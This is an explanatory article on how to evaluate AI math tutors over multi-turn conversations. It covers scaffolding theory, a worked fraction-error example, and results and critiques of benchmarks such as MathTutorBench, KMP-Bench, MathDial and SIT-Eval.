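# How to evaluate AI tutors in multi-turn conversations

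## What a tutoring conversation is and what good tutoring means

An AI tutor is a language model that helps a student learn over several exchanges. The student writes an attempt or a question, the model replies, and the student tries again. Each message from either side is a turn, and the whole conversation is a session. A tutor model is any language model in the tutor's role, whether a company sells it as a tutor or a researcher has told it to act like one.

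Tutoring sessions can be long. Zhang, Ross and colleagues released 462 transcripts of remote one-on-one lessons, almost all in math, between human tutors and children in grades 2 to 7 in *When Help is Unhelpful*. The average lesson lasted 54 minutes and had 384 turns of fewer than ten words each. These lessons were spoken, so typed conversations with a model may follow a different pattern, but they suggest how much teaching happens in small steps.

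Tutoring takes more than answering a question such as "What is 1/2 plus 1/3?", where the reply "5/6" finishes the exchange. A tutor has to work out from the student's words what the student understands, choose a response, and then read the next turn for signs that it worked. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, calls this cycle the tutoring loop. It notes that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back and asks a guiding question or points at the mistake. Most existing systems do not follow the whole loop. Of the 88 studies the survey coded, only 20 built an explicit representation of what the learner knows, and 14 of those used it to choose the tutor's next action.

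People, like machines, can know a method without being able to teach it. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote by the psychologist David Wood, describes pairs of six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money to buy something. One child in each pair knew how to count on from a 10-pence coin (10, 11, 12), while the other still counted the coin as one. Some of the children who knew the method could not help their partner with it. One girl helped hers by picking up the coin, saying that it was 10, and counting on slowly. Later she started him off and left him to continue. The next day he did a range of counting-on tasks alone.

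### One mistake and three replies

A student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The student has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A correct method rewrites both fractions in sixths, which gives 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. Suppose that a tutor model could send any one of these replies:

- **Reply A** gives the full solution and the answer, 5/6.
- **Reply B** says "Nice try, check your work."
- **Reply C** asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2.

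After Reply A, the student has a solution to read and no calculation left to do. The student may compare the solution with the failed attempt and see why adding the bottom numbers does not work, or may type "ok thanks" and move on.

Reply B leaves nearly all the work to the student. The student can guess from the word "try" that something is wrong, but then has to find the error and a better method. A student who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms may check that 1 + 1 is 2 and 2 + 3 is 5, and find nothing to fix.

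Reply C leaves the student to see that 2/5 is less than 1/2, and then that adding 1/3 to 1/2 cannot give a result smaller than 1/2. The student then still has to find the right method. The question also assumes that the student can compare 2/5 with 1/2, but a student who is shaky on fractions may not be able to.

### Ideas from education research

**Scaffolding** is temporary support that makes a task more accessible, as when a tutor draws a bar in six equal pieces so that the student can see a half and a third in the same units. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross set out the idea in a 1976 paper on how one person helps another solve a problem. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, identifies three characteristics: contingency (the help fits what the student can do at that moment), fading (the tutor gradually withdraws the help, and so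 is no longer drawing the bar by the tenth problem) and transfer of responsibility to the student.

Wood describes contingency almost as a procedure. He distinguishes five levels of help, which the fraction example can illustrate:

| Level | What the tutor does | With 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general comment | "I'm not sure about that." |
| 2 | Names something specific to do or look at | "Look at the size of the pieces you are adding." |
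| 3 | Adds a nonverbal cue, such as pointing | The same remark, with both bottom numbers circled |
| 4 | Offers a choice that sets up the next action | "Shall we cut both bars into fifths or into sixths?" |
| 5 | Demonstrates the action | Rewrites 1/2 as 3/6 and 1/3 as 2/6 |

When a learner struggles, the tutor offers help at once, and more if that fails. When the learner succeeds with help, the tutor offers less the next time. Wood treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help this learner needs. He found that tutors often repeat what they have already said and add detail instead, which obscures the message.

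Reply A is Level 5 and Reply B is close to Level 1. Reply C is harder to place because it directs attention to something specific, like Level 2, but has the two-way form of Level 4. We can't judge much from the level alone, because Wood's rule depends on what came before. A full demonstration follows the rule after several failed hints, but not as an opening move.

Wood concedes that fully contingent tutoring is an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve. He also could not say in advance how long a tutor should let a learner struggle. The computer tutors he built with Heather Wood therefore gave help only when the learner asked for it. But children who know less are, on average, also less likely to look for help when they are in trouble. A tutor model that waits for the student to ask has the same problem.

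The psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the **zone of proximal development** as the distance between what a child can solve independently and what the child can solve with an adult's guidance or with more capable peers (the passage is reproduced in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*). A student who cannot add 1/2 and 1/3 alone, but can once someone suggests cutting both into sixths, is working inside the zone. Vygotsky was writing about the development of mental functions, which he thought lags behind learning, but people who evaluate tutors apply the idea to single exercises. If the student answers 2/5, the tutor knows they cannot yet do this sum alone, but has to try a hint to find out how far it would carry them.

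**Productive struggle** is effort on a difficulty that the student can still make progress on. A student who draws a half and a third and puzzles over why the pieces do not match is struggling productively, but one who works out 2/5 for the fourth time probably is not. Zhang and colleagues describe the tutor's role as leaving room for effort and stepping in when the difficulty stops being productive. They use "over-scaffolding" for support that removes more of the thinking than the situation requires, and "push for rigor" for a request for harder or more independent thinking, such as asking a student who has reached 5/6 to explain why the bottom numbers are not added.

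**Feedback that tells the student what to do next** is the part of good tutoring most closely tied to the wording of a single reply, such as "Draw 1/2 and 1/3 on bars of the same length and compare the pieces." In *The power of feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) reviewed the evidence and concluded that feedback is among the strongest influences on learning, but that its effect can be negative as well as positive. In *Know Thy Impact*, an ASCD article for teachers, Hattie later regretted one of his slogans about giving students more feedback, because as much feedback is ineffective as effective. A University of New Brunswick guide lists three questions for feedback to address: where am I going, how am I doing, and where to next? People who evaluate tutors use the term "actionability" for the last of these, meaning how clearly a reply tells the student what to do next.

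**The assistance dilemma** is the choice between giving help and withholding it. If the tutor tells the student to use sixths, the student finishes this sum but may be lost at 1/4 + 1/5, and if the tutor says nothing, the student may never finish this one. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem in a 2007 review of experiments with tutoring software. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short entry that draws on their review, places it at the center of the debate between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. The entry proposes finding the best amount of assistance for a given goal and state of the student's knowledge, instead of asking which side is right.

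If the best amount of help depends on what the student knows, a grader needs to see the conversation that led up to a tutor's reply to grade it properly.

### The working parts of an evaluation

A **criterion** is one stated quality that a grader checks in a reply or a session. "The reply does not reveal the final answer" is a criterion, and so is "the student can tell what to do next." A **rubric** is a set of criteria with the labels or points a grader may give for each, such as "yes," "partly" and "no."

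The grader may be a teacher, another trained person or a **judge**, a language model that grades the reply using the conversation and the rubric. Judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of replies, but evaluators have to check whether their grades match those of people.

Some evaluations also need a student to answer the tutor. A **simulated student** is a language model that plays this role, so that researchers can test a tutor without a real child. For the fraction example, the researcher might instruct the model to add tops and bottoms and to stop only when given a good reason. It is hard to make the model follow this instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated students learned unrealistically well, even when given the real student's transcript to imitate. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulated student that is easy to exploit can reward a tutor for the wrong thing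 without anyone noticing.

### From three questions to finer criteria

*The AI Teacher Test* (Tack and Piech, 2022) was an early attempt to test language models as teachers. It used three questions from a 2021 Stanford report on large general-purpose models: does the model speak like a teacher, does it understand the student, and does it help the student?

To get answers, Tack and Piech took 52 points in real lessons where the teacher was drawing out or supporting the student's understanding. At each point, they had OpenAI's GPT-3 and a chatbot named Blender write the next reply. Raters from a crowdsourcing site then read part of the conversation and two of the three replies (the real teacher's, GPT-3's and Blender's), and picked the better one on each question. After removing seven raters who kept favoring the reply in a certain position, they had 4,782 comparisons from 113 people.

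They turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Each reply *i* gets a score α*ᵢ*, and the chance that a rater prefers reply *i* to reply *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)). On helping the student, the teachers' replies scored on average 0.75 higher than Blender's and 0.93 higher than GPT-3's, which corresponds to raters preferring the teacher's reply about 68% and 72% of the time.

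Both models are long outdated, so their scores are now useful mainly for lessons about method. An automated measure of how well a reply builds on the student's words found no significant difference between teachers and models on these same replies, although human raters found clear ones. The teachers' replies were not a gold standard either, since 22 to 31% of them, depending on the question, scored below zero, the middle of the scale. In one lesson, a student correctly completed a sentence with the word "excitement." The teacher said "ok good" and went on to a new sentence, while Blender praised the word and asked for more. Raters preferred Blender's reply on all three questions.

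These replies came from lessons in English as a second language. Tack and Piech also had math exchanges, but only as isolated pairs of one student turn and one teacher turn, which pilot raters found hard to judge without context. Most later work is about math, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* describes a research competition that soon adopted the method, using it to grade the three best of eight teams by hand. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, considered the method's questions too abstract, and the fraction example supports this criticism. One rater might say that Reply A helps the student more because it explains everything, while another might choose Reply C because it leaves the student something to work out. Both answers fit the question about helping, but the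 votes cancel out and the result doesn't show why the raters disagreed.

Maurya and colleagues therefore proposed eight narrower criteria for replies to mistakes. "Understands the student" became, in essence, whether the tutor recognizes the mistake, and "helps the student" became whether it offers correct and relevant guidance. Whether the reply reveals the answer and whether it is actionable became separate criteria. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition, which Tack helped organize, with five tracks on replies to mistakes. The TutorMoments benchmark of Zhang and colleagues goes further by making the grade depend on the student's situation, so a hint can count in the tutor's favor when a student is stuck but against it when the same student is ready to work alone.

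## What accuracy on math problems does not measure

The simplest way to test a math tutor is to give it problems and count the right answers. Researchers often use GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, each with a single numerical answer. A program can grade them all without anyone deciding what good teaching is.

Accuracy scores on math problems no longer separate models very well. *MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy on GSM8K rose within a few years from 10.4%, for a model with 175 billion parameters, to 88.2%, for one with 7 billion. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) calls this type of test saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise, and contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Four of the eight models it tested solved between 88% and 94% of the problems. When the same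 four wrote tutoring replies, an automatic grader preferred their replies to a real teacher's in 6% to 64% of cases, depending on the model.

### Solving and teaching come apart

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures solving and teaching separately in KMP-Bench, a benchmark for math from kindergarten to grade 8. In the solving test, a model answers a problem and then two harder follow-ups, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation, and the paper reports accuracy on the last one. In the teaching test, the model writes the next tutor turn in an unfinished session, and a judge compares it with a reference reply on criteria such as explanation and questioning. In a third test, the model decides whether a student's solution is right, finds the first wrong step and explains the error.

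The clearest comparison is between general Qwen2.5 models and versions of the same size tuned for math (all scores are out of 100):

| Model | Solving | Diagnosing errors | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2 | 65.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 83.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 34.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.1 | 3.4 | 23.6 |

These are older models, so their ranking is of little use for choosing a tutor today. The comparison is still useful because the models in each pair share a family and size and differ mainly in training. The two large models solve problems about equally well, but the general one scores almost twice as high on teaching. In the small pair, the model that is better at solving problems scores 31 points lower on teaching.

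The 3.4 should be interpreted with care. Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the first wrong step in 2.8% of cases and gave a valid reason for the error in 1.7%, but when asked for a corrected solution, it got 52.3% right. It could often replace the student's work with its own, as Reply A does, without being able to say what the student had done wrong. It scored 44.1 on another test in the same benchmark that also involved finding the first wrong step, so part of the failure may come from trouble with the three-part instructions.

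The teaching scores may also partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, not only whether it knows how to teach. Shi and colleagues told each model what kind of tutor to be and which teaching principle to apply, and math-tuned models are often bad at following instructions. Liang and colleagues found that four such models kept solving problems when told to write new ones. A model that ignores instructions is a bad tutor even if it knows how to teach. Math tuning doesn't hurt every skill besides solving, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote better follow-up problems than its general counterpart (86.3 against 81.3).

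A different method gives a similar gap. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated student that got stuck, wandered off topic or made mistakes on GSM8K problems, and a judge that checked each tutor turn against 12 rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed the applicable rules 17% of the time, compared with 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, in 55 of 100 sessions the math model produced gibberish until the conversation reached its length limit, so much of this gap reflects an inability to hold a conversation at all.

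With a short tutoring prompt, two newer general models in that test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed 75% and 73% of the applicable rules. The problems were meant for grade school, so weak math ability does not explain the rules these models broke.

### The seven tasks of MathTutorBench

Macina and colleagues divide tutoring into knowing the math, understanding the student's work and writing a good reply. They test these with seven tasks:

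| Task | What the model has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | Solve a word problem | Right final answers |
| Socratic questioning | Write guiding questions for the steps of a solution | Word overlap with stored questions |
| Solution correctness | Decide whether a student's solution is right | F1, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms |
| Mistake location | Find the first wrong step | F1 |
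| Mistake correction | Solve the problem after a conversation containing a wrong answer | Right final answers |
| Scaffolding | Write the tutor's next turn | Win rate against a teacher's reply |
| Pedagogical instruction following | Write the next turn from a prompt that lists good tutoring behavior | Win rate against a teacher's reply |

A small model trained to rank tutoring replies decides the wins. The last two tasks each have a standard version and a hard one with a longer conversation. The scaffolding results, in percent, look like this beside plain problem solving:

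| Model | Kind | Solving | Scaffolding | Scaffolding, longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | Tutor | 94 | 64 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 91 | 63 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 90 | 50 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math | 88 | 6 | 5 |
| SocraticLM | Tutor | 73 | 39 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 70 | 61 | 46 |
| ScienceTutor | Tutor | 62 | 37 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 60 | 64 | 45 |

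Macina and colleagues conclude that specializing a model for tutoring makes it worse at solving problems. The best evidence is SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on tutoring. Its scaffolding win rate is 33 points higher than the original model's, but its solving accuracy is 15 points lower. It also became much worse at judging whether a student's solution was correct, with F1 falling from 0.43 to 0.05.

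Across the eight models in the table, the correlation between solving and scaffolding is about −0.06. LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, solves the most problems and shares the top scaffolding score with Llama-3.2-3B, which solves the fewest. Eight models are too few to establish much, but the table shows no sign that better solvers are generally better or worse tutors.

The second conclusion is that specialized tutors maintain their teaching quality better as a conversation gets longer. LearnLM and ScienceTutor maintain theirs, while all four general models get worse, Llama-3.1-70B by 14 points. SocraticLM is an exception among the specialized tutors and drops by 11 points. A prompt that lists good tutoring behavior raises GPT-4o's win rate in the longer conversations from 46% to 70%, slightly above LearnLM's 67% with the same prompt. These longer conversations average about six turns, while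 the human lessons described earlier averaged 384.

### Scores that look interactive

A reply that teaches little can still score high on any of several measures that seem closer to tutoring because they involve a conversation, a teacher's words or a student who reaches the answer.

To test accuracy over several turns, Liang and colleagues' MathChat benchmark extends each GSM8K test problem into a three-round conversation, with two follow-up questions written by GPT-4. A program checks whether the last number in each reply matches the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% in the first round to 73.0% in the third, and that of DeepSeek-Math, a math-tuned model, fell from 79.4% to 35.7%.

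Some of this drop is expected. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *x*, and the second answer depends on the first, its second-round accuracy should be about *x*². DeepSeek-Math scored 48%, compared with an expected 63%. Liang and colleagues say that only the math-tuned models scored below this estimate, but by their own figures GPT-4o did too, with 78% compared with an expected 92%. The follow-up questions were also designed to be more demanding, so the drop is not due only to conversation length.

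Losing track of a problem would matter in a tutor, but the user in these conversations has no misunderstanding to clear up and simply asks the next question. The program also checks only the last number in a reply. If the student has written 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, Reply A passes because it ends with 5/6. Reply C asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, and the program marks it wrong because its last number is 1/2.

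Two other MathChat tasks come closer to tutoring. In one, the user tells the model that a solution is wrong and asks for a correction, and DeepSeek-Math succeeded 74% of the time. In the other, the model had to find the error without being told there was one, as a tutor usually must, and explain it. GPT-4 graded these explanations from 1 to 5, and DeepSeek-Math averaged 1.38 for diagnosis. Math-tuned models often repeated the wrong solution or confirmed it.

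**Overlap with a teacher's text.** BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares a reply with a reference reply by counting the runs of words they share. Let *p*₁ be the share of single words in the tested reply that also appear in the reference, *p*₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four. Then

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference, and equals 1 if there is none.

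Suppose the teacher wrote "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" and a tutor model writes "Is 2/5 more or less than 5/6?" If each fraction and the question mark count as one word, the replies share 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 runs of four words. BLEU is then 0.71 out of 1, which is very high, even though the model's question gives away the answer. "Draw both fractions on bars of the same length" is a good hint, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the teacher's question.

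BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, so a paraphrase can score well. But it still measures closeness to one teacher's reply, even though several quite different replies might be equally good.

*MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) used both BLEU and expert ratings on a collection of about 3,000 tutoring conversations between human teachers and a simulated student. A small version of Flan-T5 scored 9.7 out of 100 on BLEU and a larger version scored 7.8, but expert raters found almost no difference in how correct their replies were or how much room they left the student to think. The paper also measures overlap between the reply and the problem as a rough check that the tutor stayed faithful to the material, but warns that more overlap may simply mean the tutor is telling the student more.

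MathTutorBench uses BLEU to score Socratic questioning, which Mussabayev and colleagues criticize as too rigid. The results partly support this criticism. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranks second of the eight models on that task, but it almost never beats a teacher when it has to write a reply.

*Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced TutorEval, a benchmark that covers science as well as math. According to Mussabayev and colleagues, the model answers 834 questions about textbook material, and GPT-4 grades each answer against a list of key points.

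Checking a reply for key points is a reasonable test of whether a model can explain something. For "How do I add 1/2 and 1/3?", the key points might be to find a common denominator, rewrite the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6, and add the numerators. A reply that covers all three would get full marks. But the test ends before the student responds, so it can't show whether the student understood. The student might read the explanation and then write 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9, still adding the numerators and denominators separately.

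**Whether the student gets there.** In MathDial, Macina and colleagues also let tutor models hold whole conversations with a simulated student, and proposed two measures. Success@*k* is the share of conversations in which the student reaches the right final answer within the first *k* turns. Telling@*k* is the share in which the tutor states that answer before the student has reached it. A later paper, *Developing a Tutoring Dialog Dataset to Optimize LLMs for Educational Use* (2024), writes them as

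Success@*k* = *N*(correct, *k*) / *N*(total)

Telling@*k* = *N*(telling, *k*) / *N*(total)

Its definition of telling leaves out the condition that the student has not yet found the answer. Read literally, it would count a tutor as telling for saying "Yes, 5/6" to a student who has just worked that out.

The pair is a real improvement on accuracy, because a tutor can no longer get a perfect result by announcing the solution. With *k* = 10, the results were:

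| Tutor | Success@10 | Telling@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 82% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 32% |
| Flan-T5, trained on MathDial | 39% | 4% |
| Repeats "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% |

The program in the last row knows no math and ignores everything the student writes, yet it still "succeeds" a quarter of the time and never tells the student the answer. The simulated student could evidently fix some of its mistakes without any teaching, so success on this measure does not always show that the tutor taught anything.

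Success@*k*, as defined, also doesn't exclude students who merely repeat an answer they have just heard, so evaluators need to read it together with the measure of telling. Both measures track only the final answer. If the tutor writes "Change it to 3/6 + 2/6 and add the top numbers," the student has only 3 + 2 left to do. The conversation counts as a success with no telling, but the tutor has done the part the student didn't understand. Mussabayev and colleagues make the same objection about steps revealed too early, and Macina and colleagues acknowledge that solving one problem now is not the same as learning in the long term.

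### Correctness as a condition

A tutor still has to get the math right. If it calculates 1/2 + 1/3 as 2/5, it will congratulate the student on that wrong answer. A tutor that correctly gets 5/6 but treats 2/5 as larger than 1/2 could send Reply C and then reject the student's correct response to it.

The KMP-Bench results suggest that a model must be able to solve a problem to diagnose errors reliably, but that this ability is far from sufficient. Every model that solved fewer than 75% of the last follow-up problems scored below 35 on diagnosing errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on both, with 91.2% on the problems and 86.3 on diagnosis, although it may have had an advantage because it helped to write the test material. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 76.1% of the problems but scored only 3.4 on diagnosis.

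Giving the tutor a worked solution can help, but the tutor still has to check the student's math, because students do not always follow that solution. For example, a student who writes 6/12 + 4/12 = 10/12 is right even though the worked solution never uses that denominator, and the tutor has to recognize this. MathDial supplied the worked solution, yet expert raters judged only 43% of ChatGPT's replies correct, compared with 98% of the human teachers'. The student errors in that dataset came from ChatGPT's own wrong solutions, which may have made them especially hard for ChatGPT to spot.

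Accuracy on isolated problems is a weak check of an AI tutor. In MathTutorBench, Llama-3.1-70B solved 91% of problems presented alone, but reached the right answer only 19% of the time when the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. The student's mistake may have misled Llama, or Llama may have responded like a tutor and never stated a final number. The score doesn't show which happened.

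A more useful evaluation checks whether every mathematical statement in the replies is true, whether the tutor's verdict on the student's work is right, and whether the hint would lead toward a valid solution. Reply C passes all three checks without containing the answer. In history or essay writing, where there may be no single right answer, the first check still applies to facts, but the other two are harder to settle. Nearly all of the evidence here comes from school math, much of it from GSM8K.

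A reply that fails this check should fail the evaluation, however encouraging or well phrased it is. This rule also guards against the opposite error of grading only teaching style. Llama-3.2-3B ties for the best scaffolding score in MathTutorBench but gets 40% of the problems wrong, and a grader that favors guiding questions may not notice when one misleads the student.

Passing a math test should not earn an AI tutor points that can make up for poor teaching. In MathTutorBench's scaffolding task, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beats the teacher's reply 6% of the time and ScienceTutor 37%. Averaging these scores with the models' solving scores hides most of that difference, giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B 47 and ScienceTutor about 50.

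Checking for correctness misses most of the failures that remain among capable models. Shi and colleagues examined 676 replies by the model DeepSeek-V3 that had lost to the reference reply, and attributed only 4.8% of the losses to factual errors. The most common fault, at 32.5%, was giving too much or too little help. In one case, a student had just solved a problem on the order of operations and asked for a harder one. The tutor provided one, and its math was correct, but it also gave the order in which to do the operations and a hint that the answer was a whole number between 0 and 10, which took away some of the challenge the student had asked for.

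## Choosing the conversation to test: fixed histories, replays and simulated students

An evaluator needs a conversation before there is any reply to grade. The cheapest way to get one is to take a stored conversation, have the tutor model write the next turn and grade that turn alone. The most expensive is to collect what happens when real students use the tutor. Replays and simulated students lie in between:

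| Test conversation | What it holds constant | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history, one graded reply | Every word before the reply | How the tutor responds to a known situation | What the student does next, and any pattern across turns |
| Short replay of a real lesson | The real student's words up to the cut | What the tutor does with a real difficulty over a few turns | How the real student would have continued |
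| Full session with a simulated student | The problem and the student's instructions | The tutor's habits over a whole session, including breakdowns | Whether a real student would have reacted that way |
| Logs of real students | Almost nothing, unless the evaluator assigns tutors at random | What students actually write, ask and ignore | What another tutor would have done with the same student |

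Methods further down the table cost more, but they are not always more realistic. For example, a fixed history from a real lesson contains a real child's words, which a session with a simulated student may not.

MathTutorBench's scaffolding task and KMP-Dialogue, the teaching test in KMP-Bench, use fixed histories. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversations, calls such tests static because the model's reply has no effect on later turns. In an interactive test, the model's replies change the input it gets next.

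A fixed history lets the evaluator change one detail while keeping the rest the same. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) did this with 75 situations from an intelligent tutoring system, software that keeps an explicit model of what the student knows. The study removed details such as the student's errors from the prompt and examined how the models' teaching advice changed. Adak and colleagues describe the models' sensitivity to this information as limited. In the fraction example, an evaluator could delete the student's 2/5 and leave only the problem. If the tutor asks the same question either way, it was not responding to the mistake.

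A replay also starts from a stored conversation, but the tutor model takes over from there. The evaluator might cut the record of a real lesson just after the child writes 2/5 and let the tutor model teach the next few turns, as Zhang and colleagues do in TutorMoments. A simulated student has to answer in place of the real child. Any fault in the simulation can affect the rest of the conversation, so it helps to keep the replay short.

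Simulating a full session takes more model calls than testing one reply to a fixed history. One run of GPT-5 in SIT-Eval, the benchmark by Mussabayev and colleagues, took 650 turns for 100 problems. With one call each for the student, tutor and judge per turn, that makes 1,950 calls, while writing and grading one reply to each of 100 fixed histories takes 200. But a full session can expose failures that build up gradually. Adak and colleagues cite work on Spanish tutoring in which tutor models told to keep to a learner's level drifted away from it over long conversations. MathTutorBench can't show much of this drift, because none of its conversations has more than 10 turns.

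Logs can show that students hardly use the tutor. Adak and colleagues cite a school experiment in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring. But logs are a poor way to compare two tutors unless students were randomly assigned to them. If keener students chose one tutor, its sessions will look better for that reason alone.

### When another tutor wrote the history

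In a fixed history, the earlier tutor turns come from a teacher or another model. The tested model receives them as its own earlier turns and may continue in the same manner. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that operate software during a conversation, acknowledges that its stored histories can act like a set of examples, pulling later replies toward the same style and inflating their scores.

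Suppose the stored tutor has asked the student with the 2/5 three short questions in a row. A model that would have opened with Reply A, the full solution, may now ask a fourth short question. The grader will then credit the model for withholding the solution, even though it would not have done so on its own.

The history can also make a good tutor look worse. If the tutor in the stored conversation has already told the student to use sixths, the tutor being tested has little left to ask about. Mussabayev and colleagues describe the effect of someone else's turns as unpredictable. In MathTutorBench, six of the eight models did worse with longer histories, and Macina and colleagues suggest that simple questioning strategies begin to fail in longer conversations. Any help those six models got from copying the teacher was evidently too small to prevent the drop.

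An evaluator can check for this distortion by placing the same student turn after two histories from different tutors. If the tutor models rank differently after the two histories, part of the score comes from the history.

### Four acceptable replies and a poor session

The tutor tells the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, and asks if cutting both into sixths would help. The student types "ok." The tutor explains that you turn 1/2 into sixths by multiplying the top and bottom by 3, and asks what 1 × 3 is. The student types "3." The tutor praises this, explains that you do the same to 1/3 but multiply by 2, and asks what 1 × 2 is. The student types "2." In its fourth turn, the tutor says that this makes 3/6 + 2/6, that the pieces are now the same size, and that the student only has to add the top numbers. The student writes 5/6.

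A grader who saw any one of these turns alone would find little wrong with it. The math is right, the tone is friendly, no reply states the final answer, and each gives the student something to do. A strict grader might think the tutor mentioned sixths too early, but a hint that size is reasonable for a student who is stuck.

Over the whole session, the tutor found the error, chose sixths as the common denominator, chose the multipliers and decided when to add. The student worked out 1 × 3, 1 × 2 and 3 + 2, which takes no understanding of fractions. To solve 1/4 + 1/5 alone, the student would have to make all the decisions the tutor made here.

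Grading single replies misses this because no single reply contains the fault. The student answered the second turn's question correctly, so by Wood's rule the tutor should have helped less in the third turn, but it gave just as much help. A fixed history makes the fault even harder to see, because a model that wrote only the fourth reply isn't responsible for the first three. The same tutor has to write all four replies, and the grader has to ask a question about the whole session, such as which decisions the student made.

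How a session goes also depends on the student. A student who asked "why sixths?" after the first turn would have forced this tutor to explain, and the session might have gone better.

### How SIT-Eval works

SIT-Eval, from October 2026, puts a tutor through a planned series of situations. A session on a GSM8K word problem works like this:

1. A program draws a student action for each turn from a list of nine, all with the same probability. The student can give an ambiguous reply, describe a specific confusion, be stuck, wander off topic, show emotion, nudge the tutor (probably with a request such as "Can you just tell me the answer?"), get a step right, get a step wrong or present the solution. A fixed random seed sets the sequence, so every tutor faces the same actions on the same problem.
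2. The simulated student writes a message that performs the action, even if the tutor has just asked about something else.
3. The tutor model replies.
4. The judge checks that the student really performed the action, and skips the turn if not.
5. The judge marks each rule that applies to the action as followed or broken. The tutor's score is the share of applicable rules it followed.

Each of the 12 rules is an if-then statement that matches a student's situation to what the tutor should do. Three cover Socratic questioning: the tutor should not reveal new information, should ask one leading question, and should release information in portions. Under the other nine, the tutor should clarify ambiguity, explain or adapt, stay on task, respond to emotion, encourage the student, recognize wrong steps, recognize right ones, accept a correct final answer without interrogating the student, and summarize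 the solution at the end.

In a sample session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped a student work out how much money Gerald has left if he and Julia split $100 in the ratio 3:2 and he spends $10. Claude passed 25 of 29 checks. Two failures came when the student wrote "I don't understand" and Claude gave a more specific prompt containing two questions instead of asking what was unclear. At the end, the student, who had just been stuck on dividing 100 by 5, suddenly gave the correct answer, $50. Claude asked to see the first step, which failed the checks for accepting a correct answer and summarizing the solution. Many teachers would have asked the same thing, since nothing in the session explains how the student got $50.

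### What SIT-Eval found

Five general models took the test twice, once with a short tutoring prompt and once with a prompt containing all 12 rules. These are the percentages of applicable rules they followed. The last three columns are for the 12-rule prompt.

| Tutor model | Overall, short prompt | Overall, all rules in prompt | Clarifying ambiguity | Socratic questioning | Concluding the problem |
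|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 82 | 47 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 73 | 31 | 83 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61 | 67 | 9 | 68 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 75 | 62 | 24 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 | 60 | 2 | 54 | 52 |

Four of the five improved when they could read the rules, which is unsurprising because the judge graded them on those same rules. GPT-5 got worse mainly for a technical reason: 265 of its 650 replies were empty. (The text of the paper gives its score as 52%, not the 62% in the results table.)

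The models were worst at clarifying ambiguity, following that rule about 12% of the time on average across all 14 combinations of model and prompt. When a student said something unclear, the models usually guessed what it meant. Claude had the best result, 47%, but that may have been a lucky run. Over five repeats, it averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 10 points, although its overall score barely varied.

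Mussabayev and colleagues name Socratic questioning as the other main weakness. The average score for it across the 14 combinations is 61%, and much of the shortfall comes from breaking the rule against revealing new information. With the short prompt, GPT-5 followed that rule in 49% of checks and Claude in 59%. The tutor in the fraction session also revealed new information.

Tutors scored lower on concluding the problem than on Socratic questioning, with an average of 44%. (The averages printed in the paper are somewhat higher, but put the three categories in the same order.) The $50 case suggests that part of this weakness comes from the test, because a student whose actions follow a random plan can suddenly give a correct answer, and a tutor that questions it loses points.

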